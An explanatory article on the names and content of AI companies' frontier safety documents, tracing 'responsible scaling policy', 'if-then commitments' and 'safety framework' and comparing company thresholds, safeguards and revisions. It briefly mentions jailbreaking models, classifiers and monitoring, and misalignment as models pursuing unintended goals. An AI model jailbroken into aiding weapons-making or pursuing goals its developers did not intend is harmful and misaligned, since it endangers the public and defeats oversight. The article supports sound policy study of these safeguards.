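# "Frontier safety policy", "safety framework" and related names for AI companies' safety documents

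## What the documents are and where "responsible scaling policy" came from

Since September 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published documents stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI chose Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind chose Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers, governments and legislators have added names for the whole class, including "safety framework", "frontier AI safety policy" and "if-then commitments". Critics dispute what some of these names imply about the documents. "Company safety document" is a neutral description.

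The documents concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. Most have four parts. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. It promises evaluations, which test whether a model has reached or is near the threshold. It describes safeguards, mainly limits on what users can get out of the model and security for its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run it. Finally, it explains what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, which can mean holding back a release or pausing development of stronger models.

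Biological weapons are the usual example, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a simple version. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a language model could guide a terrorist through the laboratory protocols for making a dangerous pathogen. Its developer would need to make sure that nobody, including its own staff, could get such help from the model, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not prevent the theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough. If it could prevent both, it could keep offering the model, which would probably also be good at medical research.

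If its safeguards fail, a company may have to stop using a model it already has or hold off on building the next one. "Scaling" in "responsible scaling policy", the oldest of these labels, refers to building the next model.

### Anthropic's title and ARC Evals' definition

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The first version committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures it had set for them (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals were developing under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. In announcing the policy, it recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" that framework.

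ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later, on 26 September. Although Anthropic published first, the acknowledgements show that "responsible scaling policy" was a generic label before Anthropic made it the title of its own document. ARC Evals in turn credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

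METR defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures. The policy also specifies when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying AI systems, or scaling up their capabilities, until those measures improve. "Scaling" here covers training bigger models as well as improving tools and plugins, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), since all of these can make a system more capable. Anthropic gave a similar definition but mentioned only more computing power and better algorithms as means of scaling.

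ARC Evals then listed five components of a good RSP:

- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be.
- Protections: the parts of the developer's current protective measures that it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model goes past the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, and to treat any dangerous model it already has with enough caution.
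- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it carries out its commitments, that outsiders can check on this and criticise the policy, and that it does not change the policy hastily or out of sight.

Response is the most demanding part of an RSP for a company. ARC Evals thought that adequate protection against some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction or to automate AI research, might depend on scientific advances with no predictable timeline, and it wrote that an RSP might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. But even in this original conception, an RSP could include an exception to the promise to stop. A developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors' scaling to be unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees,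 its board and state authorities that it was invoking this clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

These are components of a *good* RSP. ARC Evals did not say how many of them a document could lack and still be an RSP, and much of the later argument about the label stems from that omission. The group also did not claim the phrase as its own. It warned, "Different parties might mean different things by 'responsible scaling'", and presented its page as an account of what it considered important about the idea.

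### Other versions that autumn

Other parties were using the phrase. In a footnote, ARC Evals cited a press release from a California state senator, a speech by then UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's blog post.

The UK government soon adopted a longer form, "responsible capability scaling". This was one of nine areas in which it asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The word "capability" makes explicit a point ARC Evals had left to a footnote, that the thing to watch is what a model can do, however it came to be able to do it. The government's phrase also dropped "policy", so a company could describe its practice under that heading without having a document called an RSP.

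In October 2023, OpenAI announced that a new team would write a Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). "Risk-informed" is a weaker claim than Anthropic's "responsible", because a company can say that it took risk into account without saying that its decision was responsible. OpenAI published the document on 18 December under a different title, the Preparedness Framework.

By then, the people who followed these documents most closely often used ARC Evals' term for all of them. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, has a topic page called *Responsible Scaling Policies*. The page described the subject as "proposed by ARC Evals" with "a version implemented by Anthropic", but the posts it collects include several about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. "RSP" could now mean either Anthropic's document or any document of that kind, whatever its publisher called it.

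### The dispute over the name

Some of the readers ARC Evals most wanted to persuade disliked the name from the start. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed the objections in a written dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (29 October 2023). Habryka thought the term wrongly suggested that the speed of scaling is what matters most for acting responsibly with AI, that it is clearly possible to scale responsibly, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default.

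He quoted James Payor, who had made a similar complaint on Twitter. Payor thought "AGI (artificial general intelligence) Scaling Policy" would be a more honest name. He felt the existing name implied that there was no reason to just stop, and that it seemed designed to make it harder to coordinate a halt to AI development. Payor added that he otherwise liked the content.

The complaint is only partly true of ARC Evals' actual proposal. ARC Evals discussed indefinite pauses, so it plainly did not assume that scaling can always go ahead safely, and the name misrepresents the proposal on that point. But ARC Evals did build in a presumption in favour of continuing, since a developer under an RSP halts only if evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals counted this as a merit because it hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it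 too early to worry. Someone who believes that developers should stop now would object to that arrangement under any name. After complaints from readers, ARC Evals edited its post on 26 October to clarify that it did not consider RSPs a substitute for regulation, and that it did not consider conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

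Greenblatt agreed that the term was bad and probably a mistake, but he was less troubled by it and said he might be underestimating the importance of names. Habryka worried about people who would never read the documents, and expected them to take away little more than "these people say they are being responsible".

Habryka also thought that the definition was confused, because the level of capability a developer can handle safely is a matter of fact, and a policy can only record what the developer believes about it. Greenblatt fixed this by adding the word "claim", so that an RSP sets out what a developer *claims* it can handle, which gives outsiders something definite to argue with. This definition is better than the published one. It also removes most of the praise implied by the label, because a claim to be scaling responsibly may be false.

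Another difficulty was that only one RSP existed. Habryka felt that people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy, which he thought had no real force, with the ideal version that people at ARC Evals had in mind. Anthropic had left its requirements for the more dangerous future models to be written later, and both men called this part an IOU. Because the ideal and Anthropic's policy shared a name, praise for one could easily be taken as praise for the other.

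Habryka's alternative was "conditional pause commitments". Companies would state the conditions under which they would stop scaling, or stop trying to develop AGI in other ways, and the conditions under which they would resume, so that others could criticise them. The name emphasises stopping and doesn't imply that the company is being responsible. Greenblatt preferred it both as a term and as a concept, but his reservation was that it doesn't mention countermeasures, even though whether a company needs to pause depends on which ones it has in place. He conceded that adding them made the name terrible. Another suggestion in the dialogue was that ARC Evals should have used the term "scaling policies" and then advised companies on which ones would be responsible. That would have separated describing a policy from judging it, and the label would probably have lost only some of its appeal to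 the companies meant to adopt it.

None of these alternatives caught on, and the question of what to call the documents came up again in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish what the official text called "safety frameworks". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* nevertheless reported the news as "AI companies agree to RSPs in Seoul". Readers of a LessWrong post about the same commitments argued over whether to keep using the term "RSP".

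One commenter wanted to reserve "RSP" for Anthropic's document and call the class "voluntary safety commitments". This commenter argued that the public and governments should judge whether a company's scaling is responsible, and that using Anthropic's title for everyone's documents causes confusion. A critic of RSPs had asked for the same renaming in October 2023. Another commenter answered that "voluntary safety commitments" is far too broad, since it would include a company that promises to report security incidents but says nothing about what it will do when its models become more dangerous. This commenter was not attached to the word "responsible" and suggested "tiered scaling policy" or "iterated scaling policy", but thought a specific design should have a specific name. Even people who doubted the value of RSPs would need one to explain how a later, better kind of policy differed. This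 argument persuaded at least one participant.

It left open what the specific design was. Hjalmar Wijk, in a comment in the same discussion, offered a list of what distinguishes an RSP:

- It has scaling commitments, which govern whether the company creates a model in the first place as well as whether it releases one.
- It has red lines, set in advance, beyond which even creating a model would be unsafe given the company's current practices. Some of these would probably mark points past which the company admits that it does not know how to ensure safety.
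- It provides for updates in stages. Where the company does not yet know which safeguards would be enough, it promises to stop at an earlier and manageable point until it has published a new commitment and the public has had a chance to examine it.
- It offers evaluations and accountability, with evidence that outsiders can check that the company will not suddenly cross a red line and will carry out its safeguards faithfully.

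Wijk gave the example of a company promising to have superb safety practices by 2026, including enormous alignment spending and security that could withstand a state's hackers. Wijk thought this would be an amazing commitment but not an RSP, because the company would not have said when those measures would stop being enough or what it would do if a dangerous capability appeared before 2026.

The respondent replied that no existing document met this standard. The respondent thought Anthropic's came closest, because the company had promised not to scale up to its fourth risk level before publishing a new version of its policy. But as far as the respondent knew, Anthropic had not promised the public a chance to examine that version. In all the existing documents, the company's own leaders would decide when safeguards were sufficient, and they did not commit to disclosing their reasoning. There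 were therefore no RSPs on a strict definition, while on a loose one "RSP" meant little more than a voluntary commitment related to scaling.

The dilemma is not so severe, since Wijk had said that a document could lack a few of the items and still seem like an RSP overall. But the list describes what its author hoped such documents would become. One participant noted what the published ones had in common: a strong focus on evaluations, an assumption that development continues until someone finds evidence of danger, and an assumption that company executives decide when the safeguards are good enough. This description fits the documents of spring 2024 better than the list does, but it gives no reason to call them "responsible".

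The participants disagreed about whether it was too late to change the term. One said that "RSP" was imperfect but more or less established, and predicted that usage would change only if METR or several leading companies together tried to change it. Another replied that the term was established only within a small circle of people in AI safety and effective altruism, and that policymakers knew what voluntary commitments were but mostly had never heard of RSPs. METR adopted a different label that August.

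## How "if-then commitments", "safety framework" and "frontier AI safety policy" came into use

"If-then commitments" and "safety framework" were already in use when METR changed its label in August 2024. An if-then commitment is a promise, while "safety framework" and "frontier AI safety policy" are names for a kind of document. A company or a government can make the promise without publishing such a document, though writers often use all three terms for the same thing.

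### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment did much to spread the term "if-then commitments". Karnofsky, who had helped METR with its responsible scaling policy proposal, noted in a footnote that institutions had generally used different terms for similar ideas since that proposal. He credited "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper without giving its title. That paper is almost certainly *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which used the phrase in October 2023.

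Its 24 authors mainly wanted regulation, including government powers to license and pause the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until regulations were in place, they wanted major AI companies to make if-then commitments, which would detail the specific safety measures each company would take "if specific red-line capabilities are found in their AI systems" and be independently scrutinized. The revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, keeps this wording almost unchanged and adds that regulators should use the best of the companies' commitments to inform standards for everyone.

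Unlike either version, Karnofsky's definition covers what a company should do if it finds the capability before the safety measures are ready. Under his definition, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both if it needs time to prepare them.

His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he roughly defines the person as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance as one above 10%.

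The "then" covers the same two dangers as METR's pathogen example, misuse and theft. The developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both protections are needed because users can "jailbreak" a model (talk it out of its training to refuse harmful requests), and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training altogether. A developer that can't provide both protections should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

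Writing down a tripwire is much easier than telling whether a model has reached it. The ideal experiment would ask novices with a model and basic equipment to make and release a weapon, then compare them with novices who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky described some substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen but pose similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play a future model over Slack, to learn which steps novices need help with. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler tests, such as questions about biology, that are strictly easier than advising a weapon-maker. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't show that it is close. A developer relying on such tests therefore has to introduce its safeguards early to leave some margin.

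Karnofsky wrote that "a company or regulator" might adopt this example, and he hoped that policymakers would eventually base regulations on the commitments that had proved practical. The term "if-then commitment" applies regardless of who makes the promise or where they write it down. A company's safety document usually also covers other matters, such as who approves decisions and how the company may amend the document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists if-then commitments as one method of reducing risk, alongside others such as staged release and user vetting, and notes that several developers use them as part of their safety frameworks.

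A document can also contain the elements of an if-then commitment without quite making one. Karnofsky pointed out that Google DeepMind's first framework described dangerous capabilities and levels of safeguards but didn't specify which safeguards went with which capability.

The name "if-then commitment" avoids the main complaints about "responsible scaling policy". It doesn't imply that the company is responsible, and it leaves room for countermeasures, which Ryan Greenblatt thought "conditional pause commitments" left out. Its weakness is that it sets no standard for the capability or the safeguards, so a company that promises feeble safeguards against an improbable capability has also made an if-then commitment. Karnofsky also said that if-then commitments don't suit every risk, particularly harms that build up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises alone were unlikely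 to keep risks low.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI) and seven from elsewhere: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

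The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, the companies promise to:

- **I.** Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
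- **III.** Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
- **IV.** Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot achieve this.
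- **V.** Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above.

The other paragraphs deal with internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The closest thing to a definition of "safety framework" is a remark in paragraph VIII that paragraphs I to VI describe the framework.

Paragraph IV is an if-then commitment, but its threshold is a level of risk, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire and METR's original proposal rely on capabilities. A closing note allows companies to define thresholds using capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting, or other relevant factors. This flexibility has an advantage, because a dangerous ability does less harm behind good safeguards, but it also makes the promise harder to check. Outsiders with access to a model can test what it can do, but they have much less evidence for judging a company's conclusion that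 the remaining risk is tolerable. The note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but under paragraph IV the company makes that assessment itself.

Like the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the promised documents RSPs. It summed up the news as "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies" and described the existing documents as "RSP-ish". The post also noted that the commitments leave open where the thresholds should be and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and considered both crucial. Four months later, Karnofsky wrote that the same sixteen companies had promised "frontier safety policies".

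Four more companies signed later. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai after the UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these documents that could be found, and seven companies' first versions date from 3 to 17 February 2025, so the deadline seems to have had some effect.

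Eight of the twenty signatories still had no such document at the end of that year, according to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", but METR left it out too, presumably because it doesn't deal with severe risks from frontier models. A document with "safety framework" in its title is therefore not always the kind the companies promised in Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same total and notes that the eight include all three Chinese signatories.

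### METR's "frontier AI safety policy"

METR introduced its new label, "frontier AI safety policy", on 29 August 2024 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents. The label omits "responsible" and "scaling", the two words that critics had objected to, and uses "frontier AI", as the Seoul commitments do. METR treated it as a new name for an existing idea. In a later edition, it wrote that it had introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023, when its own term was still "responsible scaling policy".

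"Policy" and "framework" mean the same thing here. METR used both words for the three documents in a single summary. It later defined frontier safety policies as protocols that leading AI companies use to keep the risks of developing and deploying state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published a month after METR's first comparison, defines "AI safety frameworks" in very similar terms.

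METR counted twelve such documents in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. These are the titles METR gave in December, with the dates on which Zhu found that the companies first published them:

| Company | Title in December 2025 | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
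| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 10 February 2025 (draft) |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 |
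| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 |

Only Anthropic and Magic call their document a policy, while nine companies call theirs a framework. Some companies have also changed their titles. Meta's second version, from April 2026, is the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which brings back "scaling", a word METR had dropped from its label. xAI renamed its document at the end of December 2025, putting "Frontier Artificial Intelligence" in the title. Zhu still counted twelve companies in September 2026. METR has kept its term too. In its updated index, *Published company policies*, which includes Anthropic's July 2026 version, METR still offers help to companies "exploring frontier AI safety policies".

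For its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each document:

| Element | Documents with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
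| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. METR noted in its original comparison that every policy used capability thresholds, but by 2025 a quarter of policies did not, so it is hard to tell what the label requires.

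Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do sort their systems into levels, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Naver divides systems into low risk, risk identified and high risk, and doesn't deploy the high-risk ones. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, from low to very high. NVIDIA gives each model a score from one to five, and a model with the top score needs a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee. These are levels of risk, which the Seoul text allows, so lacking capability thresholds doesn't in itself break the Seoul promise. But they aren't the kind of commitment Karnofsky described. None of the three companies has named an ability that would trigger stronger protection, and NVIDIA's top score triggers an approval procedure.

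Limiting "frontier AI safety policy" to documents with capability thresholds would reduce the class to nine. The term would then have a definite meaning, close to what METR had in mind in 2023, but it would exclude companies that published a document to keep the promise they made in Seoul. METR's wider usage includes them, but the documents then share very little beyond safeguards for a product's release, some form of accountability and a plan to update the rules, which most companies with a risky product could claim to have. Even the subject matter varies. Cohere's framework covers insecure code and discriminatory outcomes, and METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA don't focus solely on catastrophic risk. Most clearly, the twelve companies all signed the Seoul commitments and published a document that METR accepts as a response to them, or had already published one. METR says that listing a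 document is not an endorsement. In practice, a reader can tell from the label roughly what a document is about, but not what the company has promised.

The counts also don't measure how firm the promises are. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds because of a passage about thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Meta's first version ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Its second permits release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, which Zhu classes as a weakening. Meta would probably still get credit for having conditions for halting deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the twelve companies' documents, is better evidence on quality. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 54%.

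### "Frontier AI safety framework" and Google DeepMind's title

Outside METR, "framework" has become the more common word, often in the phrase "frontier AI safety framework". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an issue brief called *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase, capitalized, for all documents of this kind. So does a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which reported that "at least 12" companies had published or announced one.

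Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Its title differs from the generic term "frontier AI safety framework" only by the word "AI", which people often leave out, as in the title of the study that found the 18% median. G42's title is identical to the generic term. Capitalizing the generic term can also give the impression that all the companies have signed up to a single Frontier AI Safety Framework. The abbreviations can cause confusion too, since FSF usually refers to Google DeepMind's document and FSP to any document in METR's class.

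The mistake matters when someone quotes a specific provision. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Amazon's and Microsoft's do not. A sentence about what "the frontier safety framework" requires could therefore be true of Google DeepMind and false of most other companies. The easiest fix is to put the company's name before the title.

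## How the labels fit Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's documents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their documents heavily, so a label that fitted one of them in 2023 may not fit it now. These are the main versions:

| Document | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate terms for dangerous abilities and for safeguards |
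| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security requirement |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | New thresholds and safeguard requirements |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
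| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Extra, lower capability levels |

Anthropic's public version log also includes versions 2.1 and 3.1 to 3.3. Google DeepMind lists its versions on a page called *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI announced its second version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

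The last version in each group seems to be the one in force in December 2026, though OpenAI may soon replace its own. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, but still linked to the April 2025 version. It doesn't seem to have published a successor since.

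### Levels of ability and levels of protection

Anthropic's "ASL-3" is an AI Safety Level (ASL), meaning a set of safeguards, whereas OpenAI's "High" is mainly a level of ability. The two are easy to confuse partly because, in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, an ASL could refer to a model as well as to its safeguards. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has used "Capability Threshold" for the ability and "ASL" only for the safeguards. A model with ASL-3 safeguards may not have crossed the matching threshold, since Anthropic has applied safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed it.

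OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also refers to safeguards that meet a "High standard", so "High" can describe either the danger or the protection.

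Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Level (CCL). Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a CCL as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has identified. Each CCL has a lower "alert threshold", which should flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that appear at a lower level of ability.

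The areas differ between companies and have changed over time. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the original four as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind now covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and, as a single area, machine learning research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend).

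Two companies may set different thresholds for the same capability, such as speeding up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of this OpenAI test.

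### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

According to METR's list, the versions in force at the end of 2025 were Anthropic's 2.2, OpenAI's 2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0. Suppose one of these companies found that its new model could give someone with a basic scientific education real help in making a known biological weapon.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers | What the company can't do without the safeguards |
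|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Train or deploy the model |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Misuse safeguards and security controls at the High standard | Release the model outside the company |
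| Google DeepMind | First CBRN level: enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | A recommended level of security, and deployment safeguards with a safety case | Release the model outside the company; further development depends on security |

The thresholds are similar, and all three companies would have to hold back a public release. They differ mainly over development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model, but requires a halt to development only at Critical. In biology, a Critical model is one that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human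 intervention. Helping novices with known threats isn't enough to make a model Critical.

Version 3.1, from the following April, explains Google DeepMind's rule most clearly. Deployment safeguards have to be good enough before the company releases the model externally, and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) informs that judgment. Internal use and further development depend instead on security for the weights, but Google DeepMind can decide that its security is adequate without reaching the recommended level, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The security requirement is formally a condition on development, but it would probably stop development only if Google DeepMind judged its own security to be poor.

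In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models, including classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The same month, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect the weights from theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but Anthropic relaxed the safeguards required by its if-then commitment just as it had to put them in place.

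### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the if-then label

OpenAI's version 2 contains if-then commitments in Karnofsky's sense. Its central table pairs every threshold with safeguards, and each of the three Critical entries requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. It points out that OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. When OpenAI released version 2, it also said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

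Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated Critical. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is adequate, and it announced Astra's safeguards and the designation together. It had also begun to rewrite the framework as the model approached the threshold. The promise to halt therefore looks easy to satisfy. But Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which is substantial and suggests that OpenAI's thresholds have some effect.

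Karnofsky complained that the first version of Google DeepMind's framework didn't match safeguards to capabilities. Later versions partly address this by recommending a security level for protecting model weights at each CCL. For deployment, they give a process for choosing and reviewing safeguards. Under version 3.1, the company may determine the specific measures when a model reaches the CCL, because it says it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate for models beyond the current frontier.

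That is a fair point about the technology, but it leaves readers knowing only that Google DeepMind will do something before it releases such a model, not what it will do. Version 3.0 introduced explicit decisions on whether risks are acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 allows those decisions to take into account what other companies' public models can already do. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". "If-then commitment" describes this document only loosely, and fits its security provisions better than its deployment provisions.

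### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic described its original policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of them. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

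In version 3.4, Anthropic's plans are close to its recommendations for the threat of novices making weapons. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects, but does not guarantee, that this will meet the standard it recommends to all developers. The plans and recommendations differ much more for AI that automates research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such AI should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's own CEO and teams backed by a leading state. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment, and get better at finding jailbreaks. These measures could do a lot of good, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make that argument.

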